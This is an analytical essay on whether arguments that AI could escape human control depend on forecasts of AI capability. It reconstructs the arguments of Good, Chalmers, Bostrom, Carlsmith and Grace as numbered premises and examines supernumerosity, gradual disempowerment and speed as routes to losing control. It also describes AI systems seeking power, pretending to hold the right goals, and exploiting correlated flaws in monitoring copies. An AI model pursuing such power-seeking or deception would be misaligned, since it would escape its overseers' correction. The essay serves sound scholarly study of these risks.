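# Whether Questions About AI Capability Growth Must Be Settled Before Arguments About Loss of Control Can Be Judged

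## The question and the terms it needs

Some AI researchers argue that AI systems could come to act against human intentions while humans lack any way to correct or stop them, an outcome known as loss of control. The concern is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Most versions of the argument assume that AI will match or pass human ability, and often that it will do so quickly or soon. Because these assumptions are uncertain, there is a dispute over whether anyone can judge the argument before settling how capable AI will become.

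One answer is that the discussion is premature. In the commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), the Washington think tank Brookings argued that AI capable of threatening humanity seemed remote, so there was "still plenty of time" to work out how to make it safe. Because resources were short, Brookings argued, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, went further in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). Jordan calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. He sees no harm in occasionally discussing it as science fiction, but thinks a public debate that revolves around it damages both the technology and the young people who hear it. The position has reasonable grounds, since claims about a machine nobody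 can describe are hard to test and AI forecasters have often been too optimistic.

The other answer is that people can assess the argument now. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends it in a 2026 letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker (*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). He reasons that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass humans. He concedes that progress will level off at some point, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability. He also mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. That makes Brookings' 2025 evidence of a slowdown look dated, though someone could still hold the Brookings position based on newer evidence.

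Pinker (2026), a skeptic, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, and he has given reasons for years. He and Alexander disagree about the verdict, but both think the arguments can be judged without waiting for questions about capability growth to be settled.

It is debatable how much of the dispute over AI is about capability. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the most urgent policy disputes are fundamentally about whether AI is "normal". The word comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people should think of AI as something like electricity or the internet, not as a potentially superintelligent entity. If Thompson is right, capability is a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view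 of the risk.

### Loss of control, from one incident to all of society

Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had required "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), even if they could later regain that ability. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the loosest usage technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails.

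Loss of control can be defined across this range as AI systems acting against human intentions when humans cannot correct or stop them. This definition is useful only if the speaker also gives the scale. A single incident is at the small end, and a possible example is the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blames that incident on "leaky" containment in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

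Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort the larger cases by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their mildest grade, Deviation, covers events that do some harm but stay below the economic threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

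This scale has a gap near the top. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, and might instead leave humanity completely marginalized indefinitely. That outcome is permanent disempowerment, and it counts as loss of control at the scale of all society.

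Extinction can also happen without loss of control. A group of people could use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon. So a published probability of extinction is not a probability of loss of control, nor does it set an upper or lower limit on one. Most of the well-known estimates are for extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander's estimates range from one in five to one in three.

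Two further distinctions affect how much an argument has to assume about capability. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The arguments at issue here are mostly about the active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) contends that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it.

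Some definitions of loss of control settle in advance whether it requires superhuman AI. Stix and colleagues found that some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Anyone who adopts the first kind of definition has assumed that superhuman AI is necessary, and should not present that as a finding.

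### Premises about level, speed and date

In an argument about AI risk, a capability premise is a claim about what AI will be able to do, how fast that ability will grow, or when it will arrive. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) contains all three kinds. The essay presents the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments step in.

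Their first key point, a premise about level, is that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level. This literature often refers to two levels. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work that top humans can, including learning new tasks and working autonomously. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in all relevant domains. Someone who rejects the premise may expect a plateau, which is a lasting halt in capability growth below the dangerous level, caused by either technical barriers or a ban.

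Bensinger and colleagues then say that AI with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly. This premise is about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. They cite the board game Go as a precedent, because within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Other writers base the premise on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability growth rapidly accelerates. Speed matters for control because slower growth gives people more chances to notice and fix failures.

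The essay's premise about dates is loose. It allows that AI more capable than any human could arrive within a year or two, and holds that it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away. This kind of forecast is called a timeline, and a careful one gives a probability distribution over years. Thompson cites a more precise forecast from Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build better versions of itself by 2028. Bengio and colleagues are much less specific, writing that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

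People often conflate these premises and then object to the wrong one. In a 2024 remark quoted by Brookings, LeCun said that general intelligence would not arrive as an event and would take "years, maybe decades". He was objecting to claims about speed and date, while granting that AI would reach that level. Pinker, in the passage that Alexander reproduces, objects to the premise about level. He denies that intelligence is a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence because, he says, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Someone who argues only that AI will eventually reach a given level can accept everything LeCun said there, but would still have to answer Pinker's objection.

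### Validity, soundness and two kinds of probability

Suppose a family lives beside a river and keeps its boiler in the cellar. Someone offers them this argument:

1. If the river rises above four meters, water will enter the cellar.
2. If water enters the cellar, it will wreck the boiler.
3. The river will rise above four meters this winter.
4. So the family will lose its boiler this winter.

The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The family can confirm that it is valid without looking at the river, but whether it is sound depends on the weather.

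Without the third line, the remaining premises still support the weaker conclusion that the family will lose its boiler if the river rises above four meters this winter. This shorter argument is also valid. Even in a dry August, a surveyor can investigate whether it is sound by measuring the cellar door and checking how high the boiler stands.

Real cases call for probabilities. Say the surveyor puts the chance of losing the boiler at 80 percent given that the river passes four meters. That is a conditional probability. The river authority says the river has a 5 percent chance of passing four meters in any one winter, and in a winter without a flood the boiler has a 1 percent chance of failing anyway. The unconditional probability of losing the boiler this winter weighs both possibilities:

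0.80 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0495, or about 5 percent.

The flood accounts for 4 of those 5 percentage points. A nearly watertight house, with a 5 percent chance of damage in a flood, would have the same 4 points if it stood beside a river that flooded four winters in five, so we cannot tell from the total which house the family lives in.

For AI, conditional risk is the probability of loss of control if AI reaches a stated level of capability, and unconditional risk also accounts for uncertainty about capability. Bensinger and colleagues make a conditional claim about extinction, which they say is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports an unconditional claim by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade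 at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's number could combine a high probability of reaching the relevant capability with a low conditional risk, or the reverse.

The comparison with a river has limits. A gauge can measure a river's height, but if Pinker is right, intelligence has no equivalent measure, so "given that AI reaches level X" may not describe a definite situation. A cellar also stays the same as the water rises, whereas AI developers might use more capable AI to monitor other AI, which would improve the defenses as the danger grew. Bensinger and colleagues make their claim about current methods of making AI safe. A later arrival date would leave more time to improve those methods, so a premise about timing can also affect the conditional estimate.

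### Four meanings of "evaluating the argument"

Evaluating an argument about loss of control can mean any of four things, and people who disagree about what must come first often don't say which one they mean.

The most modest way to judge an argument is to grant every premise, including those about capability, and check whether the conclusion follows. An argument that moves from "AI will surpass us" to "AI will escape our control" with no premise about what the AI would aim to do has a gap, regardless of how AI develops.

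The second meaning is to estimate the conditional risk, which requires the evaluator to specify the level of capability assumed. It is harder to know whether anyone can say much about how such a system would behave without having seen one. In the same commentary that called superintelligence remote, Brookings also said that building it would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on misalignment, the problem of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Brookings and MIRI are therefore closer on conditional risk than their reputations suggest.

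An estimate of the unconditional risk has to include a view about whether and when the capability will arrive, which could be a settled answer or a spread of probabilities. Hubinger, Irving and Alexander all estimated the risk of extinction without waiting for agreement on capability. Ball thinks that arguing over such figures misses the point because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real counterargument concerns the framing.

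The last step is deciding what to do, which also depends on costs. Suppose the boiler is worth $20,000 and a $300 barrier would stop half of all flood damage. If the river has a 5 percent chance of flooding, the barrier prevents $400 of expected damage a winter and pays for itself in the first. If the chance is 1 percent, it prevents $80 and takes almost four winters to pay for itself. Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Brookings' claim that there was plenty of time also concerns what to do. It was advice about where to spend effort, and someone could accept it and still think the conditional risk is high.

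The need to settle capability first may differ among these four tasks. It also depends on whether "settle" means proving that superintelligence is possible, agreeing on a probability, or plainly stating an assumption.

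## Writing the argument out and finding its capability premises

Most arguments about loss of control come as essays or books, so anyone who wants to know how much one depends on claims about capability has to rewrite it as numbered premises. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) did this in *The Singularity* for the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that numbered premises show opponents what they have to deny and let everyone weigh the consequences of denying it. This had mixed success, because when he answered 26 commentaries in a reply with the same main title, he counted seven wholehearted skeptics, only three of whom had engaged with his premises in detail.

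Once the premises are written down, they can be sorted by what would make each one false. A capability premise depends on the level, speed or date of AI progress. A premise about AI goals depends on what an AI system would try to bring about. A premise about the human response depends on what people would do, such as refusing to deploy a system or shutting it down. A premise about harm depends on how bad the result would be. A premise that could be false for two of these reasons is usually two premises, and it helps to split it.

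### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the original version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It can be written like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at all intellectual activities. (definition)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (capability: level)
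3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (follows from 1 and 2)
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. (capability: speed)
5. Someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. (capability: level and date)

The numbered argument moves from "could" in line 3 to "would" in line 4. For that step to hold, the machine has to actually do the design work, and each round of improvement has to be large enough to keep the process going. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his statement that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but lines 1 to 4 do not depend on it.

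None of these premises concerns what the machine would aim to do. Good raised the matter in a condition at the end of his best-known sentence, and loss of control enters his argument only there. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the condition in *Superintelligence* (2014), while Chalmers quotes the passage without it.

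Chalmers made the steps more exact by defining three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters. (capability: level and date)
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters. (capability: level and speed)
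3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters. (capability: level and speed)

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. He conservatively takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Premise 3 rests on his proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Critics dispute this thesis.

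A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A worldwide ban would be a defeater, so it would not refute his conclusion, which is only that superintelligence will exist if there are no defeaters. An argument for loss of control also needs premises about goals and power.

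Bostrom adds them. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, traces the steps chapter by chapter. In simplified form, with the step about advantage spelled out, they are:

1. Several technological paths lead to superintelligence, and reaching it this century is a serious possibility. (capability: level and date)
2. Intelligent systems can help to improve their own abilities, so progress feeds on itself. (capability: speed)
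3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. (capability and human response)
4. Cognitive ability does not determine what final goals a system has. (AI goals; Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis")
5. Whatever their final goals, superintelligent systems are likely to want as many physical resources as possible. (AI goals; his "instrumental convergence thesis")
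6. A system that took all the resources on Earth would use humans as mere means, and human civilization would end. (harm)

So existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The map lists attempts at control separately, as a problem this conclusion creates. There, Bostrom holds that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, because it would probably see ways to manipulate the world that humans don't, and so its designers would have to get its motives right.

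The step from self-improvement (2) to decisive advantage (3) needs the most explanation. A project's AI starts to contribute to its own improvement, and eventually contributes more than the rest of the world does. The project's lead over its rivals then grows large enough for it to overpower them. Whether this happens depends heavily on how fast capability grows. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. If their systems' capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every week, six months contains 26 doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of about 67 million.

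The alignment researcher Paul Christiano identified this dependence in a discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that a fast enough jump in capability would give its owner a decisive lead, especially if most of the world did not expect it. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The group also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano pointed out that this would bring the team to about $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of total output. Another participant replied that the team would not need most of the world economy and that outmatching a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.

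### The power-seeking argument

Joe Carlsmith wrote his version while at the research funder Open Philanthropy, and he relied much less on explosive growth. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, begins by defining the systems he is worried about, which he calls APS systems. They have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can count.
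- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. Writing a business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner, since it would have to use plans to choose its own actions.

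He then argues that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. (capability: level and date)
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. (human response)
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. (AI goals)
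4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for instance causing over a trillion dollars of damage between them. (AI goals, human response and capability)
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (capability and human response)
6. This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. (harm)

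The argument reaches society-wide loss of control at premise 5, so someone asking only about loss of control can leave out premise 6, which concerns how bad that loss would be.

Several of these labels are debatable. Agentic planning is partly an ability and partly a matter of having objectives, so premise 1 already contains a claim about AI goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reorganizes the argument into its own claims and pairs strategic awareness with a separate precondition, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This precondition is easier to investigate separately, because researchers can look for such awareness in a system that does not outperform anyone at military strategy. Premise 4 combines even more claims, and would be false if nobody deployed the systems,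 if the systems did not seek power, or if they sought it too weakly to do much damage.

Carlsmith's bar for capability is lower than the one in the intelligence explosion argument. He says it does not require "human-level AI", "superintelligence" or "AGI", and he deliberately includes weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in combination. He has not heard of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. He also does not assume fast growth. He uses the date 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live until then and find out whether he was right, and he says the main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving within any particular period.

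Every premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Premise 3, for example, concerns how hard it would be to build safe APS systems if people could build APS systems and wanted to, so a reader can assess it while doubting premise 1. Restatements of the argument can easily drop these conditions. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, gives the premises labels such as "Incentives", "Alignment Difficulty" and "Disempowerment", and openly restates them as unconditional claims. This makes the argument easier to read, but anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the restated premises as if they were independent will count the same doubt repeatedly.

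Someone who made that mistake in the example of the family by the river would multiply the 5 percent chance of a flood by the overall chance of losing the boiler, also about 5 percent, and get 0.25 percent. The actual chance of a flood that wrecks the boiler was 4 percent (80 percent of 5 percent), which is sixteen times higher.

### Arguments that begin with "if"

Other writers start from the assumption that someone has built the dangerous system. In an outline of what she takes to be the basic case, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The outline has three steps:

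1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. (AI goals)
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, by human lights. (AI goals and harm)
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. (capability, human response and harm)

The last step also requires that the systems be able to take control of the future from humans, a capability that the word "superhuman" does not cover. Grace gives two ways this might happen. The systems could destroy humanity rapidly, either because they become exceptionally intelligent or because minds only slightly better than ours can find highly destructive ideas. Or they could gradually accumulate power and resources. Only one of these has to work, so this argument does not depend on an intelligence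 explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put a conditional in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger and colleagues, whose MIRI essay was a separate project from the book, make a similar claim about superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Their argument for it comes down to three premises:

1. A superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behavior. (AI goals)
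2. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. (AI goals)
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. (capability and harm)

They support the first by arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behavior. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win however its opponent interferes, without anything like a human desire. For the second, they argue that developers "grow" modern AI through training and have no reliable way to give it a particular goal. Their premise about the human response is that a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent the catastrophe.

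Nobody needs a forecast to examine these conditionals, as Grace's own objections show. One is that the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed AI may not be reasons to expect the dangerous kind. Grace imagines a system made of a huge number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which reliably tidies a house without looking for new ways to get houses tidied. It would be useful, but would have no reason to take over anything. Another objection is that AI may learn human values more accurately than people can write them down. People listing their values from memory might leave out something vital, as a child might leave the nose off a drawing of a face, but machine learning systems trained on many faces rarely make that kind of error. Grace concedes that this objection fails if training produces a system that only pretends to have the right goals. How good these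 objections are does not depend on whether superhuman AI is five years away or two hundred, although a nearer date may mean that today's systems provide more evidence about them.

Grace's steps are meant as claims about what would happen if somebody did build superhuman AI, which depends on how capable the system was and how they made it. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so under that reading someone certain that nobody will ever build superhuman AI could automatically accept every step. Accepting a conditional also doesn't settle how urgently anyone should act. Suppose a government accepts that superhuman AI would bring a 50 percent chance of losing control. If it sees a 40 percent chance that someone will build such AI within twenty years, it faces a 20 percent risk over that period. If it sees a 1 percent chance, the risk is 0.5 percent.

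Bensinger and colleagues need a forecast once they turn to policy. They report that MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at upward of 90 percent without an aggressive near-term policy response. That estimate no longer includes the condition "if researchers build it," so it depends on the essay's claims that the human level is not a ceiling for AI and that AI could pass it soon.

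### What each argument assumes about capability

| Argument | Level | Speed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far beyond every person at all intellectual activities | An explosion follows, at no stated rate | Probably by 2000 |
| Chalmers | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse | Decades for each step above human level | Human-level AI within centuries |
| Bostrom, as mapped in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* | Superintelligence able to control all resources on Earth | Fast enough for the first system to gain a decisive lead | A serious possibility this century |
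| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that give power, with planning and strategic awareness | None assumed | 2070, but not essential |
| Grace | Somewhat beyond the most capable human, and able to take control | Rapid or gradual | None |
| The conditional in Bensinger and colleagues | Substantially beyond humans in all capacities | Little time to learn from weaker systems | None, but methods must resemble today's |

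### Errors to look for

The last row of the table contains a premise about speed that is easy to miss. Bensinger and colleagues say that developers will have to solve many problems "on the first critical try", with little time to iterate. One reason they give, that many of the problems do not appear in weaker, safer systems, does not depend on speed. But "little time" is a claim about how fast capability grows. Words such as "first", "suddenly" and "before anyone can react" often signal such a premise. One test is to rerun the argument with growth spread over fifty years and see which steps still follow. Bostrom's step to a decisive advantage would then need new support. Carlsmith's premises would all still make sense, though he thinks slower growth would leave more time to respond to early warnings.

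"Fast takeoff" can combine several premises. Carlsmith separates five claims that people conflate: that capability rises very quickly, that it rises much faster than past trends predicted, that one actor ends up far ahead, that AI-driven feedback causes explosive growth, and that a single system repeatedly improves itself. Growth could be fast and still follow past trends, with several companies equally advanced, so someone who has evidence for one claim still has to argue for the others.

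Another error is to let "superintelligence" change meaning partway through an argument. Suppose someone argues that companies will soon build superintelligence, that a superintelligence could outwit every government, and that companies will therefore soon build something that could outwit every government. The conclusion does not follow if the evidence for the first premise is that AI will soon be somewhat better than the best mathematicians, but the second premise is plausible only for a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Replacing the word with its definition wherever it appears will reveal the problem.

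The philosophers Müller and Cannon describe a subtler version of this shift in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. They say the premise that superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, while the premise that it could have almost any goal assumes only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to an end. They argue that the two premises can't be combined because a generally intelligent system could also reflect on its goals and change them.

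A defender can repair the argument by using the instrumental sense in both places, but then has to show that skill at finding means to a goal is enough for a system to escape control. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their own goals in this way, so it is unclear why AI systems would be different. This seems a good reason to think the repair can work. Carlsmith instead lists the tasks a system can do, which avoids much of the difficulty because it does not rely on a single notion of intelligence.

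Even under a consistent definition, capability is not the same as power over the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chalmers makes a related point about the intelligence explosion, which is that people care about particular capacities, such as the capacity to do science or to take over the world, and whether each would grow along with intelligence is a further question. An argument that goes straight from "smarter than us" to "in control of us" is missing a premise about how the system would get that control.

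The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how hard it can be to supply that premise. In Grace's reading group, one participant cited them as an example of decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men had twice defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. A third view was that the comparison still held despite the help from allies, because an AI could also gain power by exploiting human conflicts.

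AI systems could also gain power without superior ability, and Bales and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Because software is easy to copy, a large population of cooperating AI systems could gain power through their numbers. People might also hand power over voluntarily. For example, a military might give AI control of its drones. An assessment based only on the intelligence of the best system would miss both possibilities.

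Critics sometimes refute one of these arguments and think they have refuted them all. An objection to the intelligence explosion counts against Good's argument, Chalmers' last premise and Bostrom's route to a decisive advantage. Carlsmith's argument is unaffected, because he says people are mistaken when they assume, as they often do, that he needs an explosion or something like it. Bales and colleagues treat the explosion as one reason to expect systems capable enough for power-seeking to be dangerous, which leaves room for other reasons. Similarly, if superintelligence is centuries away, Grace's conditionals are less urgent but no less likely to be true.

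Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who struggles to defend an argument for an intelligence explosion may fall back on Carlsmith's premises, which require less capability and no particular speed. That is legitimate, but those premises lead to the conclusion that humanity is disempowered, without specifying how or how fast. If the person still describes a single machine taking over the world within days, they are relying on the premises they gave up.

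## Testing how much capability the argument needs

The six arguments in the table above assume very different amounts of capability. A reader can test how much capability an argument needs by weakening one capability premise, keeping the other premises fixed, and checking whether a loss of control conclusion still follows. If it does, the reader also needs to check how large a loss of control it describes, because a weaker premise often supports a smaller conclusion. In the flood example, a river that rises only three meters doesn't damage the boiler but may still ruin the garden.

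Removing a premise about capability often makes an argument's conclusion less probable without defeating the argument. Suppose someone puts the risk of society losing control at 30 percent if AI becomes superintelligent and 10 percent if it stays at human level. This person is worried even without superintelligence, but their estimate is three times as high with it.

It is also easy to reduce the capability an argument requires at one step and increase it at another without noticing, so each revised argument needs a new list of its assumptions.

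### Without superintelligence

Even if AI never gets past the level of a competent professional, it could still gain power through sheer numbers, a route that Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity". A company with enough chips could run a million copies of one system for all 168 hours of the week. Even at human speed, they would do as much work as 4.2 million people working 40 hours each. If such systems ran much of the economy and many of the weapons, they would hold the positions that people need to seize a country.

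In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that even less capability might be enough. They consider it conceivable that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. This claim gives no reason to think the outcome is likely.

Supernumerosity still requires AI that can do ordinary professional work for long periods without supervision, can cooperate on a large scale, and is cheap enough to run in the millions. People also have to give it the jobs. If all these conditions are met, the argument can extend to loss of control across all of society.

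The best objection is that a group seldom gains power just by being larger. Soldiers far outnumber generals, yet mutinies are rare, partly because each mutineer has to trust the others. People also own the hardware that AI systems run on and can switch it off, and they could use some AI systems to monitor the rest.

Defenders can reply that switching the systems off would be painful once hospitals and payments ran on them, and that copies of one model have the same flaws. Suppose ten human guards each have an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to help a burglar. The chance that all ten are willing is one in a hundred billion billion. If the guards are instead ten copies of a model that the owner is 99 percent sure would refuse, the chance is close to 1 percent, because if the owner is wrong about one copy, all ten will probably help. The second reply is good when one or two models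 do most of the work. It is much weaker if the guards come from different developers and have different flaws, so the argument depends heavily on how varied the AIs are.

### Without a sudden takeoff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) drops the premise about speed. It argues that humans could lose their influence over society through many small changes, without a coup or any single system escaping human control. The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and that this dependence would end if AI took over the work.

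The process begins in the economy. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, so a shrinking share of income goes to wages. As people have less to spend, businesses have less reason to make what people want. Culture changes in a similar way once AI systems produce much of the news, art and conversation. Ideas used to spread only if people were willing to pass them on, but AI systems could now spread ideas that do people no good.

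The last support is the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave citizens leverage even where they had no vote. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI officials and soldiers could safely ignore the public. Oil states are a partial precedent, since rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers. Each change also reinforces the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can weaken the laws that might have protected workers by paying for lobbying and media.

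All of this could happen slowly. If wages make up 60 percent of national income and fall by three percentage points a year, they reach 3 percent after 19 years, and no single year looks like a takeover. The argument still assumes a high level of capability, because AI must eventually do nearly all valuable work better or more cheaply than people. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of outcome passive loss of control. It fits the definition used here only loosely, since every system might do what its owner asked even though hardly anyone wanted the overall result.

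The most serious difficulty for the argument is that a slow decline gives people time to respond. Over two decades, voters could tax AI companies, spread their ownership more widely, or reserve certain offices for humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that, under competition, a company or country that keeps humans in charge will fall behind one that doesn't. They add that people would have to respond through the same institutions they are losing control of.

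The second half of that answer is weak for the early years, when people would still have nearly all their leverage. The argument therefore has to assume that people will fail to act while they can. History is mixed on this. Governments phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer fairly quickly, but they have been much slower to cut greenhouse gases, which come from activities worth far more money. AI looks more like the second case because so much money is at stake.

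### Without hostile goals

The same test works on premises that have nothing to do with capability. If nobody assumes that AI systems will pursue harmful goals, a capability premise about speed has to do most of the work. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, runs roughly as follows:

1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in technology and society. (capability: speed)
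2. Faster change reduces human control, because people need time to notice problems, understand them and respond. (human response)
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them. (capability: speed)
4. If people are not involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad for them. (harm)

The page compares this to driving a car, where the brakes do nothing until the driver reacts. At 30 meters per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 meters before braking. In a military version, two countries might each instruct an automated defense system to answer any strike within one second. Within two minutes of a false alarm, the systems could have exchanged over a hundred strikes, all as instructed.

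How much capability this requires depends on what is supposed to be fast. AI Impacts separates four possibilities: AI systems might act faster than the people they replace, developers might produce new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar impact were produced, AI might invent other things such as weapons faster, or society might change faster. Software can already act faster than people, so the first version requires only that someone put it in charge of something important, and the damage is limited to whatever it controls. The second and third versions require AI that greatly accelerates research, so they rely on much of what the intelligence explosion argument assumed.

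The strongest counterargument, which AI Impacts itself lists, is that AI would also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. A defender of the argument can reply that automated defenses work best against dangers people foresaw, and that if people can follow neither the attack nor the defense, they have lost control even when the defense succeeds.

That second point is weaker than it seems. Anti-lock brakes act faster than any driver, but the driver still chooses where to go. Speed threatens control of society only if it extends to decisions that people now make slowly, such as whether to go to war.

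### Without any future capability

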